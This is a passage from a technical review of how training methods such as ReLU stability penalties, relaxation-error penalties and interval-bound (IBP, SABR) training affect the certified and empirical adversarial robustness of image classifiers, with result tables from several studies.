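| Convolution | Unknown | No matched pair | Size, training and verifier also differ |
| Skip connections | Unknown | 2, with incomplete results | Many unsettled queries |
| Activation function | Unknown | None | – |

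## Experiments that change tightness through training

The experiments on radius and architecture don't show which properties of a network make its bounds tight, because almost none of them included counts of unstable ReLUs or measurements of intervals. A more direct test is to change the training loss to target one such property. If verified accuracy then rises while PGD accuracy stays the same, that property is probably one of the causes of looseness.

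### Fewer unstable ReLUs

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, penalised unstable ReLUs directly. For each ReLU with input interval [l, u], they added a small multiple of

−tanh(1 + l·u)

to the adversarial loss. The product l·u is negative for an unstable ReLU, so the penalty approaches 1 for a very unstable ReLU and −1 for a very stable one. During training, interval arithmetic supplies l and u. It can mistake a stable ReLU for an unstable one but never the reverse.

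Small weights also lower the penalty. A neuron with the interval [−0.4, 0.8] has a penalty of −0.59. Dividing its weights and bias by ten leaves it unstable but lowers the penalty to −0.76, close to the −0.77 of a stable neuron with the interval [0.1, 0.3]. Training could therefore reduce the penalty without stabilising any neurons, so the counts of unstable ReLUs matter more than the penalty.

The table shows these counts for MNIST at ε = 0.1. Each row adds one technique to those in the row above. The network has two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 neurons, with about 4,800 ReLUs in total. The verifier, by Tjeng and colleagues, uses mixed-integer programming.

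| Training | Unstable ReLUs | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Verified accuracy | Average solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1,518 | 99.2% | 95.0% | 19.0% | 2,970 s |
| + ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 505 | 99.0% | 95.3% | 82.2% | 22 s |
| + removal of weights below 0.001 | 503 | 99.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% | 12 s |
| + removal of rarely switching ReLUs | 278 | 98.9% | 95.1% | 91.6% | 6 s |
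| + stability penalty | 101 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 94.3% | 0.5 s |

PGD accuracy hardly changes from the first row to the last, while verified accuracy rises from 19% to 94%. The 19% was measured on only 100 images, with a limit of an hour each. The other verified accuracies cover all 10,000 test images with a limit of only two minutes each, so the true improvement is, if anything, larger.

Most of the improvement comes from the ℓ1 penalty, which pushes many weights to zero. Adversarial training has a similar effect on a linear classifier, and Xiao and colleagues also saw sparse layers in their adversarially trained networks. But adding the explicit penalty removed two thirds of the unstable ReLUs that remained after adversarial training alone. Removing the smallest weights barely changed the number of unstable ReLUs but halved the solve time, probably because the verifier had smaller linear programs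 to solve. The resulting gain in verified accuracy has little to do with tighter bounds.

The study gives no count for a standardly trained network, so it cannot show whether adversarial training itself reduces the number of unstable ReLUs.

The next table compares networks with and without the stability penalty. All have the other three improvements, and each was verified at its training radius. An image is undecided if the verifier found neither a proof nor an adversarial example within the time limit.

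| Dataset and radius | Stability penalty | Unstable ReLUs | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Verified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | No | 278 | 98.9% | 95.1% | 91.6% | 2.9% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Yes | 101 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 94.3% | 0.1% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | No | 198 | 98.4% | 93.1% | 86.5% | 4.3% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Yes | 108 | 98.1% | 93.1% | 89.8% | 0.2% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | No | 161 | 97.8% | 91.6% | 78.0% | 5.8% |
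| MNIST, 0.3 | Yes | 102 | 97.3% | 92.1% | 80.7% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | No | 360 | 64.6% | 51.6% | 45.5% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Yes | 234 | 61.1% | 49.9% | 45.9% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | No | 666 | 50.7% | 31.3% | 7.1% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Yes | 54 | 40.5% | 26.8% | 20.3% | 2.5% |

On MNIST without the penalty, the number of unstable ReLUs falls as the radius grows, although a larger verification radius should make more of them unstable. This fits the earlier suggestion that a larger training radius stabilises neurons, but on CIFAR-10 the count rises with the radius. The undecided share on MNIST doubles while the count falls, so the count alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. Xiao and colleagues also report that some images with few unstable ReLUs took a long time to verify.

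At ε = 0.3 with the penalty, PGD accuracy is 11 points above verified accuracy, but the verifier leaves only 1% of images undecided. For nearly all the images that make up the gap, the verifier found an adversarial example that PGD missed.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, verified accuracy rose but clean accuracy fell by ten points. The penalised network is also robust on at most 23% of images, because the verifier found errors or adversarial examples for the other 77%. The unpenalised network may be robust on up to 31%, but the verifier could prove robustness for only 7%.

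### Penalising the relaxation's error

A relaxation can be exact even with unstable ReLUs, as long as its solution lies on the true graph of every ReLU. This suggests training for that condition instead. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni et al., 2020) does this for Wong and Kolter's relaxation. The method finds the perturbed image with the smallest relaxed margin, runs it through the real network, and uses the result to compute two training penalties. The first is the difference between the real and relaxed margins at that image. The second measures how far the inputs of the unstable neurons are from the points where the relaxation's lines touch the ReLU.

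In the one-input network at ε = 0.6, the relaxed margin is −0.067 + ⅔x, with a minimum of −0.333 at x = −0.4. The real margin there is 0.2, so the first penalty is 0.533. The second penalty is the average distance from each ReLU's input to the nearest point where its bounding line touches the true graph. ReLU(x) uses the chord, which touches the graph at both ends of the interval, and its input is at the lower end, so its distance is zero. ReLU(2x) uses the lower line, which touches the graph only at an input of 0, and its input is −0.8, so its distance is 0.8. The second penalty is therefore 0.4. If the second penalty were zero, the bound would be exact even though both ReLUs are unstable.

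Zhu and colleagues added the penalties to certified training, not to adversarial training. Verified error fell in all ten comparisons that included a PGD attack, but the gap between verified and PGD error narrowed in only eight, by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. In the clearest case, an MNIST network with two layers of 100 neurons at ε = 0.1, verified error fell from 14.9% to 13.3% while PGD error stayed at 10.9% and clean accuracy fell by one point. At ε = 0.3, verified error on the same architecture fell by 5.3 points and PGD error by 5.1, so most of that improvement came from greater robustness, or at least greater resistance to PGD, rather than tighter bounds.

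*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) applied the same idea outside robustness. A surrogate model is a network that replaces a complicated function in an optimisation problem, where a mixed-integer solver finds the network's extreme values. Tsay penalised the width of the hidden intervals, the number of unstable ReLUs and the gap of the LP relaxation at the training points. The gradient of the LP gap comes from the dual solution, so training does not have to differentiate through the solver. The penalties cut solve times by up to four orders of magnitude compared with unregularised networks of similar accuracy. The cause is the same for image classifiers, but the size of the effect may not carry over to them because Tsay's networks predict a single number over a fixed box of inputs.

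### Adversarial training under five relaxations

Jovanović and colleagues trained the same convolutional MNIST network standardly and with PGD at two radii, then measured the area under the curve of verified accuracy against radius. The table shows the average certified radius, which is this area divided by 100 because accuracy is in percent. Misclassified images count as zero. The last column gives verified accuracy at ε = 0.3 after certified training with the same relaxation.

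| Relaxation | Standard training | PGD, radius 0.1 | PGD, radius 0.3 | Verified accuracy after certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 0.018 | 0.048 | 0.105 | 83.7% |
| CROWN with IBP intermediate bounds | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.089 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter | 0.030 | 0.092 | 0.210 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 0.034 | 0.098 | 0.228 | 70.2% |

(hBox uses intervals for unstable ReLUs but keeps the exact linear relation for stable ones.)

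Adversarial training raised the average certified radius under every relaxation, especially at the larger training radius. The average rose about sevenfold for CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method between standard training and PGD training at 0.3, but less than threefold for IBP. The pattern was the same for a fully connected network, where IBP again improved the least. Without attacked radii, it is impossible to tell from these results how much of the improvement comes from greater robustness and how much from tighter bounds.

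Adversarial training still gives much lower certified accuracy than certified training. The network trained with PGD at 0.3 withstands PGD on 91% of images at that radius, but CROWN, the best of the five relaxations, certifies only 11.9%. All five certified training methods reach at least 69.8%.

### Why training with tighter relaxations often works worse

The relaxations rank in almost opposite orders in the two halves of the table. IBP is by far the loosest on a given network, but networks trained with it have the highest verified accuracy. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* also found that IBP training gave the highest verified accuracy in five of six combinations of dataset and architecture. In the exception, a fully connected network on a dataset of clothing images, training with CROWN and IBP intermediate bounds gave the highest verified accuracy, by 0.7 points.

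A strictly tighter relaxation can certify the robustness of any network that a looser one can, so with a perfect optimiser, training with it would give verified accuracy at least as high. When it does worse in practice, the cause must be how gradient descent searches for the weights. Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties of the loss that make this search harder.

The first is discontinuity. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a trainable weight. For any w up to 1, the network's true minimum output is 1. When w is at most 0, CROWN uses the flat lower line and gets exactly 1. When w becomes slightly positive, CROWN switches to the steeper line and the bound drops to w, which is close to 0. The gradient on one side of the jump does not reflect the jump. hBox has similar jumps where a neuron becomes stable, but Wong and Kolter's method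 and IBP have none.

The second property, sensitivity, is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If all first-layer weights move a distance δ along the gradient, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in δ. Under CROWN or Wong and Kolter's method, the bounds are ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow quickly with depth and width. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the degree is at most 60,000. The actual curves may be much simpler, but plots of these methods' losses on real networks show jumps and local optima that IBP's loss lacks.

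The five relaxations differ in several ways at once, so their ranking alone cannot prove this explanation. A more controlled experiment loosened IBP by widening every interval by a fixed amount ω before each ReLU. Other versions widened the intervals by less, so they were strictly tighter, but the amount of widening jumped as the interval's ends moved. With ω = 2, the continuous version, which used the fixed widening, reached 73.4% verified accuracy on MNIST. A version with few jumps reached 78.3%, and one with very many reached 11.3%, the level of a network that has learned nothing. Tightness therefore helped when the loss had few discontinuities, but many discontinuities more than cancelled the benefit.

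Improving one property of a relaxation often worsened another. For instance, keeping CROWN's lower line fixed removed the jumps caused by switching between lines, but it introduced new jumps elsewhere and loosened the bound. None of the modified relaxations did better than IBP.

### Combining attacks with interval bounds

Pure IBP training costs a lot of clean accuracy, because the network has to keep even very loose bounds positive. Most recent methods therefore train on a loss between the adversarial loss, which is too optimistic, and the IBP loss, which is too pessimistic. MTL-IBP is the simplest of them:

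L_α = (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP, with α between 0 and 1.

Training with L_α is adversarial training at α = 0 and pure IBP training at α = 1. The loss resembles that of Gowal and colleagues, but with attacked images in place of clean ones. For α between 0 and 1, L_α is not guaranteed to bound the worst-case loss, so a stronger verifier has to certify the network after training.

Other methods combine attacks with IBP. SABR finds an adversarial example and applies IBP only to a small box around it. The box's size relative to the full ball plays the role of α. TAPS applies IBP to the first layers and PGD to the rest.

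Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, change the adversarial half of the formula. They first train a teacher network adversarially, then train a student with the same architecture on

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α · L_IBP,

where KL measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. The first term has the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. The student can therefore learn which classes the teacher finds plausible, instead of treating every wrong class alike. This method, AD-CERT, achieved state-of-the-art verified accuracy on several benchmarks for ReLU networks. It beat a version that matches the teacher's internal features, instead of its outputs, by up to 5.40 percentage points.

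### Interval tightness after training

Combined methods work well, which raises the question of how tight interval bounds need to be. Mao and colleagues measured τ, the ratio of the true output range to the one IBP computes, for five training methods on a four-layer convolutional CIFAR-10 network. COLT uses no interval bounds in training, and IBP-R adds them with a very small weight. For ReLU networks, τ applies to small perturbations, but on a small MNIST network it stayed within about 2% of the exact ratio up to ε = 0.1. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

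| Training | Clean, 2/255 | τ, 2/255 | Verified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | τ, 8/255 | Verified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | 0.001 | – | 69.3% | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

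After PGD training at 2/255, IBP's output interval is about a thousand times too wide. IBP training makes the interval nearly exact, as the theorem on deep linear networks would suggest. PGD training at the larger radius makes τ seven times as high, but the interval is still well over a hundred times too wide.

High tightness is neither necessary nor sufficient for high verified accuracy. IBP-R has the highest verified accuracy at 2/255 despite a τ of only 0.033, because the final verifier is much tighter than IBP. Pure IBP training has the highest τ at that radius but the lowest verified accuracy, because a network can have nearly exact bounds and still misclassify too many images.

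Some tightness does seem to help. COLT and IBP-R have τ values roughly ten to thirty times those of PGD training, and at 8/255 the two tightest networks also have the highest verified accuracy. When Mao and colleagues shrank the SABR box on a larger network at 2/255, both clean and verified accuracy rose at first. Verified accuracy began to fall only when the box was about 40% of its full size and τ had dropped below 0.5. The best amount of tightness therefore depends on the radius and probably on the verifier.

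Mao and colleagues used IBP to train versions of a seven-layer network with half to sixteen times the usual width. Wider networks had lower tightness τ but higher verified accuracy on the training images, with diminishing gains. On test images, extra width raised verified accuracy in ten of eleven comparisons. With SABR on CIFAR-10, doubling the width raised it from 62.8% to 63.3% at 2/255 and from 34.1% to 35.0% at 8/255. The exception was IBP at 8/255, where verified accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Adding layers was less useful. As the number of layers grew from 3 to 13, τ fell and then rose, and verified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers.

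### Interval penalties and resistance to attacks

If adversarial training indirectly affects interval bounds, a stronger attack in training should increase the effect. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, found that the IBP loss of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks falls as the attack takes more steps. With five or ten steps, it also falls as the training radius grows. They attribute this to multi-step attacks making networks closer to linear around each image. But the IBP loss depends on logit size as well as bound tightness, and it remained far too high for any certificate.

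De Palma and colleagues then asked whether, conversely, smaller intervals improve resistance to attacks. Of their penalties, ForwAbs needs the least computation, a single forward pass. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, removes the ReLUs and computes the width of the output interval. The table compares training methods on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. N-FGSM is a one-step attack with added noise, and AutoAttack is a strong combination of PGD and random search.

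| Training | AutoAttack accuracy, 8/255 | IBP verified, 8/255 | AutoAttack accuracy, 24/255 | IBP verified, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.9% | 0% | 14.4% | 0.5% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.3% | 0% | 11.5% | 0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.1% | 0% | 15.1% | 0% |
| IBP | 29.4% | 29.0% | 16.7% | 16.6% |

At 24/255, one-step training fails almost completely, because the network learns to resist that one attack but stays vulnerable to attacks with more steps. Adding the interval penalty prevents this. Pure IBP training uses no attacks, yet it does better than ten-step PGD at that radius, and IBP certifies nearly every image that withstands AutoAttack. At 8/255, IBP training scores more than ten points lower than ten-step PGD. On CIFAR-100, IBP training was worse than PGD even at 24/255, with an accuracy of 3.8% against 6.2%.

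A strong ℓ1 penalty on the weights reduced the IBP loss much less than ForwAbs did. This suggests that the size of individual weights is only part of the problem for IBP. ForwAbs acts on the product of the absolute weight matrices, which also depends on how large weights in successive layers line up. The result is compatible with the large effect of the ℓ1 penalty on unstable ReLUs in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, which used a different architecture and a complete verifier.

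### The cost in clean accuracy, and what adversarial training leaves undone

The loss of clean accuracy from these methods depends mostly on the dataset and the radius. On MNIST, the stability penalty lowered clean accuracy by at most half a point. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, clean accuracy was three points lower with IBP-R than with PGD training, and 18 points lower with pure IBP. At 8/255, it was 18 points lower with IBP-R and 27 points lower with pure IBP. Part of these gaps may reflect different training schedules, since the IBP-R figures come from another publication. Training to resist attacks at large radii also lowered clean accuracy, and De Palma and colleagues report a large drop when they tuned their penalties for AutoAttack alone.

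The MNIST experiments best explain why adversarial training improves certificates so little. Networks with about 95% PGD accuracy ranged from 19% to 94% in verified accuracy, depending on penalties absent from the adversarial loss. The network evidently did not need the 1,518 unstable ReLUs left after adversarial training to resist attacks, but the adversarial loss did little to remove them. The small change in τ after PGD training is consistent with this explanation.

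The explanation is less complete for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where removing unstable ReLUs also reduced clean and PGD accuracy. Some of those ReLUs may therefore have contributed to accuracy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs than their penalty allows.

These experiments also explain how adversarial training differs from certified training better than how it differs from standard training. Jovanović and colleagues showed that certified radii grow with PGD training, but did not count unstable ReLUs. Xiao and colleagues counted them, but only in adversarially trained networks.
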